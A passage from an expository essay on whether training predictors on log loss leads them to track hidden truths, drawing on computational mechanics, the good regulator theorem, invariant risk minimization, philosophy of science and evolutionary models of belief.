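A small gap remains no matter how many recent symbols the predictor remembers. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) explains that cutting off the past creates an ambiguity when all the remembered symbols are 1s. The predictor then can't tell whether the length of the block of 1s so far is odd or even. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) notes that a finite Markov chain, which forecasts from a fixed number of recent symbols, can't represent the even process, although a model with two hidden states represents it exactly.

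Tracking the hidden state takes only one bit of memory. The predictor waits for a 0, which means the machine is in A, and then switches its record of the state between A and B at every 1. The machine's two states are also the causal states of the process, so any predictor that achieves 0.667 bits from a summary of the past must distinguish them in its memory.

The even process is a counterexample to the claim that a system's mechanisms can be sensitive only to what its task is about. The task is to predict 0s and 1s, but to get the best possible score, a predictor needs information about the state of a machine it never observes.

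### Differences that never reach the data

A real machine may have parts that don't show in its output. Suppose state A is really two states, A1 and A2, which differ only in that a lamp inside the machine is lit in A1. The symbols have the same probabilities in both, so every sequence is as likely as before and the best possible loss is still 0.667 bits. If the lamp switches on or off whenever a 0 appears, a predictor given the initial setting could track the lamp indefinitely, but this would not improve its forecasts. If the lamp switches at random, no predictor can track it.

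Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that one could keep adding internal states in this way without changing the data the machine generates. The causal states leave out all such additions. They are the unique coarsest description that predicts everything predictable, but more than one machine could have produced the data. The octopus on the cable could similarly learn how events on the islands were related without learning what the events were.

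The score also does not determine how a network encodes what it tracks. Hong (2026) shows in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that one can apply any reversible linear transformation to a language model's final internal states, adjust the step that converts them into probabilities, and get exactly the same forecasts. Two networks could track the same variable equally well in different coordinates, and a probe trained on one might fail on the other.

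### Predicting the next step and predicting everything after it

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved their theorems for predictors that must give the probability of every possible future, which they call the hardest job. A predictor that only has to forecast the next few symbols may need less memory. Two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the hundredth, and a predictor that treats them alike loses no accuracy until it reaches a symbol whose probabilities differ.

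Suppose a detective novel mentions in its first chapter that the butler is left-handed, and the solution in the last chapter depends on this. For nearly all the words in between, the detail doesn't affect which word comes next. A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it must store the detail when it appears or lose it. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the detail from the first chapter when it reaches the last, provided that both fit in its input, so it doesn't need to include the detail in the vector it computes at every word in between.

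Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) formalize this contrast in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They call an internal state a belief state if it predicts the whole future as well as the complete past does. A transformer can get every next-token probability right without its latest vector being a belief state. They prove that the vector must be one if the network gets those probabilities right and the current vector and the next token are enough to work out the next vector.

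The proof works forward one token at a time. The current vector gives the probabilities for the next token. That vector and the next token are enough to work out the next vector, which gives the probabilities for the token after that. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of any continuation, so the current vector must already contain everything needed to predict the future tokens. To make each vector predictable from the one before, Teoh and colleagues add a second penalty to training, for vectors that make the next vector hard to predict. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same penalty for the same reason, which is that attention does not inherently push a transformer to compress the text it has processed.

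Hong shows that a network can have either good token forecasts or a predictable internal state without the other. In one construction, part of the network's internal state fixes the next-token probabilities exactly, while another part drifts at random and has no effect on them. The token forecasts are perfect, but if one runs the state forward without feeding in new text, the squared error in the predicted state grows in proportion to the number of steps. In another, the internal state never changes, so it is perfectly predictable, but the network can forecast only from the overall frequencies of tokens. On the even process, such a network would do no better than the predictor with no memory.

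Sometimes a system can recover the state it needs from a short stretch of recent input. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) trained small networks on a point that moves around a circle at a nearly constant speed. The networks received a noisy reading of only one of the point's two coordinates, and a single reading isn't enough to tell which way the point is heading. When forecasting 16 steps ahead, a network that used only the latest reading had a mean squared error of 0.778. A network that used the last eight had an error of 0.056, even when its training had rewarded only one-step forecasts. A system can work out the direction of motion from successive readings, so it doesn't need to store the direction if it can reread them.

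If a predictor's next-token forecasts are correct after every possible past, multiplying them gives the correct probability of every continuation, however long. In the even process, for instance, the probability that two 1s follow a 0 is 1/2 × 1. This leaves open whether the network keeps the information in a compact internal state or leaves it in the text until it is needed. Researchers looking for a state that tracks a fact may therefore find it only at the points in a text where the fact bears on the next word.

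Networks can also keep more information than they need to predict the next step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on random walks encoded the walker's position on the grid, although they could have predicted the next step perfectly with less information.

### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, as proof that success requires a model of the world. Conant and Ashby (1970) published it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, whose title is also the theorem's slogan. They consider a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much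 they vary.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator sometimes responded to one event in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make its outcomes less varied by choosing more often the response that led to the more common outcome, so it would not be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would do just as well with only one of them.

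The result is a rule that assigns a response to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They conclude that a brain must form models of its environment in so far as it regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently. But such a rule can fall far short of a model in the ordinary sense. Suppose that bath water arrives either too hot or too cold, and that turning a valve left corrects the first and turning it right corrects the second. The simplest optimal regulator turns the valve according to the water, so its responses vary with the events. Now add a button that makes the bath warm whatever water arrives. A regulator that always presses the button is just as successful, and it satisfies the theorem although its behaviour doesn't vary with the water. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, noting that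 the supposed model could assign the same action to every state.

Conant and Ashby's measure of success is odd because it depends only on how uniform the outcomes are, so a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would count as optimal. They also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models by their definition, though they consider these regulators unnecessarily complex.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) mainly objects that the original theorem doesn't show that a regulator models the system internally. The theorem shows at most that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness behaves like one that first works out the system's variables and then acts on them, and a regulator could behave this way without working them out. The post then gives a modified theorem, with conditions under which the best minimal regulator does have to build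 an internal model.

The original theorem gives little support to the claim that predictors track truth. In that theorem, the regulator's response depends directly on the event, whereas a predictor has to infer hidden conditions from partial evidence. The results on causal states are more relevant because they deal with that inference and show what an optimal summary must distinguish.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

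Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its world. The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that each action leads to a new state with some fixed probability. The goals may have many steps.

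The method offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. We ask a robot either to press a green button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than *k* times. A competent robot will press green if *k* is 40 and red if *k* is 20. By varying *k*, we find that it switches at about 30, which gives us the door's probability of opening even though the robot never stated it.

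The theorem also limits the error in the reconstructed probabilities. Let *P* be the true probability of some transition, *n* the greatest number of steps in the goals, and δ the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The reconstructed probability differs from *P* by at most the square root of 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)). If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstruction was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

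*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that randomises must still favour the likelier of two options when their probabilities differ enough, so its choices reveal those probabilities, although less precisely.

These theorems do not carry over directly to pure predictors, which have no goals for us to vary and take no actions from which we could reconstruct anything. Instead, we can read a predictor's probabilities directly. If everything in the world is visible, an accurate predictor's forecasts are already the transition probabilities. The difficult case is a world with hidden variables, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in such a world would have to learn about them. Cifuentes's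 extension covers partly hidden worlds, but only for agents that succeed at many goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no world model. Even if such an agent is optimal, one cannot infer anything about the size of the transition probabilities from its choices. This result applies only loosely to pre-trained language models, although they are also scored one step at a time. A short-sighted agent only has to choose a good action, whereas log loss penalises a predictor for every error in its probabilities.

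Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of its world, but they state that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The definition of tracking requires use as well as information, so their theorem doesn't establish tracking, even in capable agents. The theorem may apply more closely to language models that developers have trained further to carry out long tasks, but those models are no longer trained only to predict.

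### Whether a predictor could do without hidden variables

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory needs to mention unobservable things to predict observations. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that, in principle, it does not. His theorem applies to any theory whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise and whose vocabulary is divided into observational terms, such as "needle" and "dial", and theoretical terms, such as "electron". It guarantees a second theory, also with recognisable axioms, that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

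To construct the new theory, one lists all the proofs in the original theory. If proof number *n* ends in a sentence that uses only observational terms, the new theory has an axiom made of *n* copies of that sentence joined by "and". The repetition doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but the number of copies identifies the proof to check. A mechanical procedure can therefore decide whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies and checking the proof with that number.

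In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel set out what he called the theoretician's dilemma, an argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they serve their purpose. If they do serve it, they establish connections between observations, but one could state those connections without the terms. A similar argument applies to predictors. A hidden variable helps only by linking past observations to future ones, and a long enough list pairing pasts with forecasts would do that without it.

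For the even process, such a list begins with the probability of a 1 after 0, which is 1/2. After 01 it is 1, after 011 it is 1/2 again, and after 0111 it is 1. The list doesn't refer to A or B, but it is infinite because a block of 1s can have any length. A predictor that tracks the hidden state needs only one bit of memory and a rule for updating it. Similarly, Craig's substitute theory usually has infinitely many axioms, and the only general way to find them is to work through the proofs of the theory it was meant to replace. Hempel himself rejected the conclusion of the dilemma, partly because theoretical terms make a theory more economical and partly because they support inductive reasoning, which goes beyond what follows deductively from the observations.

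Summaries and hidden variables can greatly reduce how much a predictor has to store. A hundred coin tosses can produce about 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences, but only 101 different numbers of heads. Hidden variables can help a predictor forecast which of 60 symptoms a patient will report. A table with a probability for every combination of symptoms has more than 10<sup>18</sup> entries, too many for any network to store or for any hospital to fill in from its patients. But if the symptoms are related only through one disease, so that they are independent of one another both among patients who have it and among patients who don't, the predictor needs only 121 numbers: one for how common the disease is, and two for each symptom.

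The best reply to the dilemma is that latent variables may be unnecessary in principle, but a system of limited size, learning from limited data, may be unable to predict well without them. Log loss does not penalise the use of memory or computation, so the pressure to economise comes from the network's size and the way it learns. That pressure favours any variable that saves memory or computation. If the hospital put everyone with the disease, and nobody else, on the same ward, a variable for the ward would shorten the table just as much as one for the disease.

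## How false models can predict well

The theorems about causal states assume that a predictor knows the exact probabilities of the process it observes. In practice, it must estimate them from limited data, and a false model with fewer quantities to estimate can then forecast better than the true one. More data solves this problem, but a predictor can still rely on a relationship that holds in its training data and fails elsewhere. Both cases are relevant to an old dispute in the philosophy of science about whether a theory's successful predictions are a reason to think it true.

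### Leaving out a real influence

Suppose that a farm's wheat yield depends mainly on rainfall and slightly on wind. We can score a forecast of the yield by its squared error, so that missing by 2 tonnes counts four times as much as missing by 1. If a predictor gives a bell-shaped range of forecasts with a fixed width, its log loss rises in step with the squared error. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, divides the expected error into three parts:

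expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in yields that no model could predict from these inputs. Bias is how far forecasts miss on average because the model has the wrong form. Variance is how much the forecasts would change if we fitted the same model to a different sample of harvests. According to Shmueli, a scientist who wants to explain yields tries to minimise bias, to represent the causes correctly. A forecaster tries to minimise the combined error from bias and variance, and may accept a wrong model to get steadier estimates.

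Suppose wind has a true coefficient of 0.1, rainfall and wind are uncorrelated, and rainfall, wind and the noise each have a variance of 1. The true model includes both inputs, and we must estimate both coefficients from past harvests. The false model leaves out wind. With *n* past harvests, the estimate of wind's coefficient is typically off by about 1/√*n*, which adds about 1/*n* to the expected squared error. Leaving out wind adds 0.1², or 0.01, however many harvests we have.

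With 25 harvests, estimating the coefficient adds about 0.04 to the expected squared error, so the false model predicts better. The estimate is typically off by 0.2, twice the coefficient, and has the wrong sign about three times in ten. With 100 harvests, the two models predict equally well. With 400, estimating adds only 0.0025, and the true model predicts better.

Shmueli's appendix gives a general condition for the smaller model to win, and lists the circumstances that favour it: noisy data, a small coefficient on the omitted input, strong correlation between the inputs, and a small sample. Applied to the farm, the condition gives these break-even points:

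| Version of the example | Harvests at which the true model catches up |
|---|---|
| As described | 100 |
| Noise variance of 4 | 400 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between rainfall and wind | about 530 |
| Wind coefficient of 0.01 | 10,000 |

The correlation between rainfall and wind helps the false model, which omits wind, because its coefficient on rainfall includes part of wind's effect. If windy years are nearly always wet, a forecaster who knows the rainfall already knows most of what the wind would add.

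The false model predicts better only because we don't know the coefficient. If we knew it was 0.1, using it would lower the expected error by 0.01 without adding any estimation error. We can also use part of the estimate. At 100 harvests, multiplying the estimate by one half adds 0.005 to the expected error, compared with 0.01 for using the whole estimate or ignoring it. Common ways of training neural networks shrink weights similarly, so a network may partly track a weak influence that a statistician would drop.

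For a language model, the relevant *n* is the number of training examples in which a given fact affects the next word. In trillions of words of training text, only three may depend on a village's population in 1890. A network may therefore ignore obscure facts because data on them is scarce, as well as because they have little effect on the score.

### Predictive accuracy and truth as separate aims

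Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, argues that it matters whether scientists seek truth or accurate predictions, based on a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. He rejects a suggestion he attributes to Ernest Nagel, that the choice makes no difference if true theories predict best. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, had already used the theorem to explain why scientists value simplicity.

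Sober compares two models of plant height in two vast fields of corn. In one model the average height is the same in both fields, and in the other the averages can differ. Surely no two such fields have exactly the same average, so we know the first model is false before measuring any plants. Yet scientists routinely test hypotheses like it and sometimes decline to reject them. This makes sense if they want to know which model will predict better, but would be strange if they wanted to know which is true.

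Akaike defined predictive accuracy by a two-step procedure. We use old data to find the version of a model that fits best, and then use that version to predict new data. The model's predictive accuracy is its average performance if we repeat this again and again. Akaike proved that we can estimate it as follows:

estimated accuracy = log-probability of the old data under the best-fitting version − *k*

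Here *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. The subtraction corrects for the tendency of a model with more of them to fit its own sample too well.

*Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism* (Sober, 2023) describes a researcher who measures 100 plants from each field and finds averages of 69 and 65 inches. If we add the assumption that heights within each field have a standard deviation of 5 inches, allowing separate averages raises the natural log-probability of the data by 16. That gain far exceeds the penalty for one more adjustable quantity, so the true model is clearly the better choice. If the sample averages had differed by only half an inch, the gain would have been 0.25, less than the penalty, and the estimate would have favoured the false model.

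Sober sums up the result as "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is good if it predicts accurately, whether or not it is true. When the equal-height model has the higher predictive accuracy, its fitted version is closer on average to the true probabilities than its rival's fitted version. Akaike measured closeness by divergence, which is the amount a wrong forecast adds to log loss. A forecaster who adopts the equal-height model therefore predicts the heights of the next plants more accurately on average, but wrongly assumes that the fields don't differ.

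The false models in these examples still track the truth, but more coarsely because data is limited. A predictor that uses one average for both fields still has an internal state that varies with the general height of the corn, and a predictor that ignores wind still tracks rainfall. The theorem also assumes that new data will come from the same process as the old.

### Relying on an effect to predict its cause

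Predicting the temperature of a room from the setting of its heater uses a cause to predict an effect. Predicting it from a cheap thermometer uses an effect to predict a cause. The best forecast will usually combine the two, even though the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a regression with this structure, and Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, retells it. In a slightly simplified form, the relationships are:

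Y = X<sub>1</sub> + noise with variance *v*

X<sub>2</sub> = Y + noise with variance 1

X<sub>1</sub> is the heater setting, Y is the room's temperature, and X<sub>2</sub> is the thermometer reading, each measured as a deviation from its average in suitable units. Draughts cause the noise in the temperature, and the thermometer's defects cause the noise in its readings.

The weights that minimise squared error are 1/(*v* + 1) on the heater setting and *v*/(*v* + 1) on the thermometer. If *v* is 1, the best forecast gives each a weight of one half. Its error is half the noise from draughts minus half the noise from the thermometer, so its error variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A forecast from the heater setting alone has an error variance of 1. Training on data from such rooms would therefore produce the mixed rule.

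We now keep the weights fixed and change the rooms:

| Variance from draughts | Variance from the thermometer | Error of the mixed rule | Error of the causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 99 | 25 | 1 |

In well-sealed rooms, the thermometer adds more error than it removes, so the causal rule predicts better. In very draughty rooms, the mixed rule predicts better, by a wider margin than before. The last row is the most serious case for the mixed rule, whose error grows without limit as the thermometer gets worse. The causal rule avoids this because it doesn't use the thermometer. Arjovsky and colleagues consider what amounts to a thermometer stuck at a million, and point out that only the causal rule keeps its error bounded across every such change, provided that the draughts stay within some limit.

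Combining data from several kinds of room doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the training data comes from two kinds of room, with *v* equal to 10 and 20. If we pool equal amounts of data from each, the best fixed rule puts 15/16 of its weight on the thermometer. In a room where *v* is 0.1, that rule has an error of about 0.88, nearly nine times that of the causal rule. Minimising the worst error across the two kinds of room doesn't help either. They prove that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors, which still favours the thermometer.

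The problem is the fixed weights, since using an effect as evidence is sound. If *v* is known and the predictor's weights are adjusted to it, the error is *v*/(*v* + 1), which is always lower than the causal rule's error of *v*. Even in the well-sealed room, the adjusted weights give an error of 0.091, compared with 0.1 for the causal rule. To get the lowest possible error in every room, a predictor should therefore keep using the thermometer and learn how much weight to give it in each room.

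### Likelihood and invariance

Lopez-Paz concludes from this example that likelihood is "neither necessary nor sufficient for truth". Language models learn by maximising likelihood, the probability they give to the training text, which is the same as minimising log loss. A true statement can have a low likelihood because improbable things happen every day, such as a particular ticket winning the lottery. A falsehood also becomes probable if enough texts repeat it.

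He proposes that truth can be recognized by its invariance, meaning that it stays the same when circumstances change. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact is invariant under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, the length of a rod depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it, but all observers agree on a certain combination of distances in space and time, so that combination is the better candidate for an objective fact. Similarly, a patient who asks for a second opinion is checking whether the diagnosis stays the same when the doctor changes.

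*Invariant Risk Minimization* turns the idea into a training method. Researchers keep data from different environments separate and train a network to transform its inputs so that the same final forecasting rule is best in every environment. In the original regression, the heater setting varies as much as the noise from draughts. The best forecast from the heater setting alone then multiplies it by 1 in both training environments, while the best forecast from the thermometer alone multiplies its reading by 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. Because the thermometer's multiplier changes, the method discards the thermometer as unreliable. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever scaling all the forecasts up or down would improve them in some environment.

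Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest that a network trained to tell cows from camels in pictures may learn to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fail on a cow at the beach. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, but shuffling the two sets of pictures together removes that clue.

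Invariant risk minimization depends on misleading correlations that vary in strength across the training data, so *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to classifying texts, builds training sets with that variation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) also identifies a simple setting in which the method prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent the method, concedes that evidence of its superiority over ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this to how hard the optimisation is and how little information a label such as "cow" contains.

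He hopes that language models will do better because their answers can show their reasoning. He proposes asking a model to answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist considering the same symptoms, and then asking it what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. He acknowledges that this cannot reveal an error found throughout the training corpus, since all the perspectives come from the same model.

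All of this is consistent with the argument that truth can be a means to prediction. That argument concerns the internal states that produce a model's probabilities, while the thesis about likelihood concerns the probability of what the model writes. A predictor can track the facts and still give a low probability to a statement that turns out to be true. In a lottery, for example, a good forecast gives a particular ticket one chance in ten million, even if that ticket goes on to win. To give that number, a predictor may have to track how many tickets the organisers sold. Once a newspaper has named the winner, the same predictor should give the winning ticket a high probability.

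Lopez-Paz's own procedure seems to depend on the model having truth-tracking states, because asking a model for different perspectives can only bring out information it acquired in training. He expects training texts to contain abundant clues about invariant mechanisms, and he accepts maximum likelihood as a way to acquire broad knowledge, though not as the final test of truth. He mainly objects to how people read off a model's conclusions.

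The regression is also a flawed example of prediction departing from truth. Working thermometers do agree with the temperature of the room, and a predictor that uses this fact estimates the temperature more accurately than one that reads only the heater. The mixed rule doesn't represent the direction of cause and effect, or the conditions under which the thermometer works. This matters to someone who wants to warm a room, because turning up the heater will work and holding a match under the thermometer will not. Nearly all the evidence in a text corpus is like the thermometer reading, in that it is an effect of the thing being predicted. An earthquake causes the reports of it, for example, so a predictor that couldn't learn from effects could learn very little from text.

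Invariance is also an incomplete test of truth. "It is raining in Lima" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so before applying the test we need to decide which changes should leave a fact unchanged. Nozick thought scientists work this out gradually, revising their facts and their list of such changes together, and Lopez-Paz agrees that there is no recipe. Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they would not have made the same mistake. Sources can copy one another or share a misconception. Ten friends, a quiz show and a careless newspaper might all name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

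Lopez-Paz makes a stronger argument when he says that a low training loss is compatible with many different rules. A network with a perfect score on sums of three-digit binary numbers may have memorised the answers for all 64 possible pairs, in which case it could fail on four-digit numbers. If the training distribution contains nothing longer than three digits, a network that has learned to carry digits would get the same score.

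### The argument from the success of science

Philosophers of science have considered the same inference, from good predictions to a true picture of the world, for human theories rather than neural networks. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1960s that if electrons did not exist, it would be a cosmic coincidence that the world behaves as if they did. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and this is now known as the no-miracles argument.

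Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered it with a list of theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we can now judge, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres thought to carry the planets, the phlogiston that burning was thought to release, and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. His most striking case is the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory made the very surprising prediction that the shadow of a circular disc would have a bright spot in the middle, and experiment confirmed it.

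Laudan also gives examples of theories that were right about something basic but predicted poorly. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly abandoned the atomic theory because it worked so badly, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was a failure for about thirty years. Atoms do exist and continents do move, but both theories were wrong about too much else. Similarly, in the wheat example, a model can include a real influence and predict worse because it estimates that influence poorly.

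Some philosophers conclude from such cases that current theories will probably turn out to be false too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to a quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over whether science was bankrupt. Leo Tolstoy predicted that later generations would see some of the era's science much as his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism. We can't tell from a list of failures how often successful theories fail, because we would also have to count the ones that lasted. But even a short list shows that a theory can predict accurately and still be wrong about what lies behind the observations.

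Sober identifies a gap in the no-miracles argument. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it would be more probable under the first. A theory is much more likely to make many accurate predictions if it is true than if it is an arbitrary falsehood. But it is just as likely to make them if it is predictively accurate without being true, so its success doesn't show whether it is true or only predictively accurate. Similarly, a network's low loss is good evidence that its forecasts aren't guesses, but it doesn't show whether the network tracks a fact or a perfect substitute for it.

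In 1980, Bas van Fraassen offered another explanation of why scientific theories succeed, by analogy with natural selection. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones predict well. Training a network selects for good prediction in the same way. This explains why we end up with successful predictors, but it leaves open how any particular one predicts well, and tracking the truth is one way to do so.

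The philosopher John Worrall proposed a middle position, structural realism, in 1989. When James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism replaced Fresnel's theory of light, physicists eventually gave up the ether but kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall describes the continuity as "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*). On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because his equations correctly described relations in the world, even though he was wrong about the nature of the things related. Henri Poincaré had argued much the same in 1900, using the same example.

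Ludwig Boltzmann, a defender of atoms, thought this gave up too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that more than equations can survive a change of theory, and that anyone who distrusts hypotheses because scientists have often replaced them should distrust equations for the same reason. Within a few years, experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in water had persuaded most doubters that atoms exist, so a theory's content sometimes survives along with its structure.

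A false theory can track something real, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. In his system, the Earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. Shmueli remarks that navigators used this astronomy until recently, although scientists had long known that it was wrong. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each go around their small circle once a year, in step with the Sun's apparent motion around the Earth. Copernicus could explain why, because these small circles reproduce the effect of the Earth's own motion around the Sun on our view of the planets. Ptolemy's forecasts therefore depended on a quantity that varied with the Earth's position in its orbit, although in his theory the Earth does not move. A transformer can also predict orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation.

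A calculator that followed Ptolemy's rules would track the Earth's motion, if tracking means having information about something and using it. But it would not represent that motion as the Earth's, and it would not help plan a journey to Mars. Structural realism naturally describes what prediction rewards, as the example of the octopus on the cable illustrated.

### Conditions that bring prediction and truth together

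With more data, tracking weaker influences can improve predictions. In the wheat example, including wind helps once the number of harvests exceeds the noise variance divided by the square of wind's coefficient, so a hundredfold increase in data makes influences a tenth as strong worth tracking. A predictor can also pool data from different tasks. If wind affects ten farms equally and each has 20 harvests, a separate forecaster for each farm should ignore wind, because estimating its effect would add 0.05 to the error and remove only 0.01. A single predictor for all ten can estimate the shared coefficient from 200 harvests, which adds only 0.005.

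Substitutes for the truth are also more likely to fail when tasks vary. In the hospital example, a variable for the ward served as well as one for the disease. If the predictor must also forecast the symptoms of people who are ill at home, only the variable for the disease still helps. For the binary sums, a table with 64 entries is enough for three-digit numbers, but ten-digit numbers would require more than a million entries, while the method of carrying stays the same length.

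Changes of environment favour truth in two ways. If half the thermometers in the training data have a noise variance of 1 and half a variance of 99, with *v* equal to 1 throughout, a predictor with fixed weights does best by giving the thermometer a weight of about 0.02 and relying almost entirely on the heater. Its average error is then 0.98. If each reading is labelled with the thermometer's make, which reveals its quality, a predictor that adjusts its weights can lower the average error to 0.745. The changes therefore push the predictor with fixed weights towards the causal rule, and let the more flexible one reduce its error by tracking how reliable each thermometer is. Readers of text face a similar problem, because newspapers, eyewitnesses and advertisements differ in reliability.

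Lopez-Paz regards the "scaling hypothesis" as the main objection to his view. It holds that a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment, and so would need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always encounter some that were missing from their training. The examples partly support both sides. A large and varied corpus contains many of the changes that separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it. But training doesn't reward a model for withstanding a change that never occurs in the data. If every thermometer in the training rooms works equally well, and *v* is always 1, the best weight on the thermometer is one half whether the model is trained on a thousand readings or a trillion.

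## Evolutionary models of when accurate beliefs pay

Natural selection, like training, acts on results. An animal's beliefs affect how many offspring it leaves only by changing what it does, just as a network's internal states affect its score only by changing its outputs. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists have modelled when accurate beliefs help, and in some of their models animals with inaccurate beliefs do better.

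In 1969 W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions always go wrong show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Levinstein and Herrmann quote the remark as an example of the common view that selection favours ways of thinking that produce accurate beliefs, because such beliefs are useful. Stephen Stich challenged this view in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). An animal that decides on slight evidence that a food is poisonous will often be wrong, but it then loses only a meal, while mistaking a poisonous food for a safe one can kill it. Selection can therefore favour safe but unreliable ways of inferring. Philosophers call this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

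### Caution without false beliefs

In a hypothetical example, an animal regularly finds a kind of mushroom that is poisonous one time in twenty. It loses 100 units of fitness, or expected reproductive success, if it eats a poisonous one, and 1 unit if it skips the meal. An alarmist animal, which believes that all these mushrooms are poisonous, never eats them and loses 1 unit each time. An animal that believes they are all safe eats them and loses 5 units on average, so the alarmist does better even though it is wrong about nineteen mushrooms in twenty.

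But an animal that correctly puts the probability of poison at 0.05 will also leave the mushrooms alone, because it compares an expected loss of 5 with a certain loss of 1. The high stakes are enough to make it cautious, so it doesn't need to exaggerate the danger. Christopher Stephens gave a reply of this kind in 2001, using a model that treats beliefs and desires separately. He concluded that selection favours reliable inference in many but not all circumstances.

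The accurate animal and the alarmist do equally well as long as the losses from eating a mushroom and from skipping a meal don't change. In a famine, however, skipping a meal might mean a loss of 20. The accurate animal then eats, because its expected loss from eating is only 5, while the alarmist still refuses and loses 15 more per mushroom on average.

A false belief can still do better than an accurate one if it takes fewer resources to maintain. Suppose that tracking the probability uses brain tissue and energy worth 0.1 units per mushroom, and that the alarmist's blanket belief uses none. Without famines, the alarmist does better by 0.1 units per mushroom. The accurate belief does better only if the animal finds more than one in 150 of its mushrooms during a famine.

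An animal may also be unable to act on probabilities and so have to treat every mushroom as either edible or poisonous. If it believes the mushroom is edible, which is most likely true, it loses 5 units on average, while the alarmist loses 1. Other false beliefs may help through their effect on the believer. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, argue that positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, are adaptive in themselves.

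### When it pays to ignore the evidence

Peter Godfrey-Smith (1991, 1998) and Elliott Sober (1994) modelled the choice between learning from the environment and responding in a fixed way, which Sober called an a priori prejudice. Learning is better than a fixed response only if the environment varies in ways that matter to the animal and the available cues reveal that variation reliably enough.

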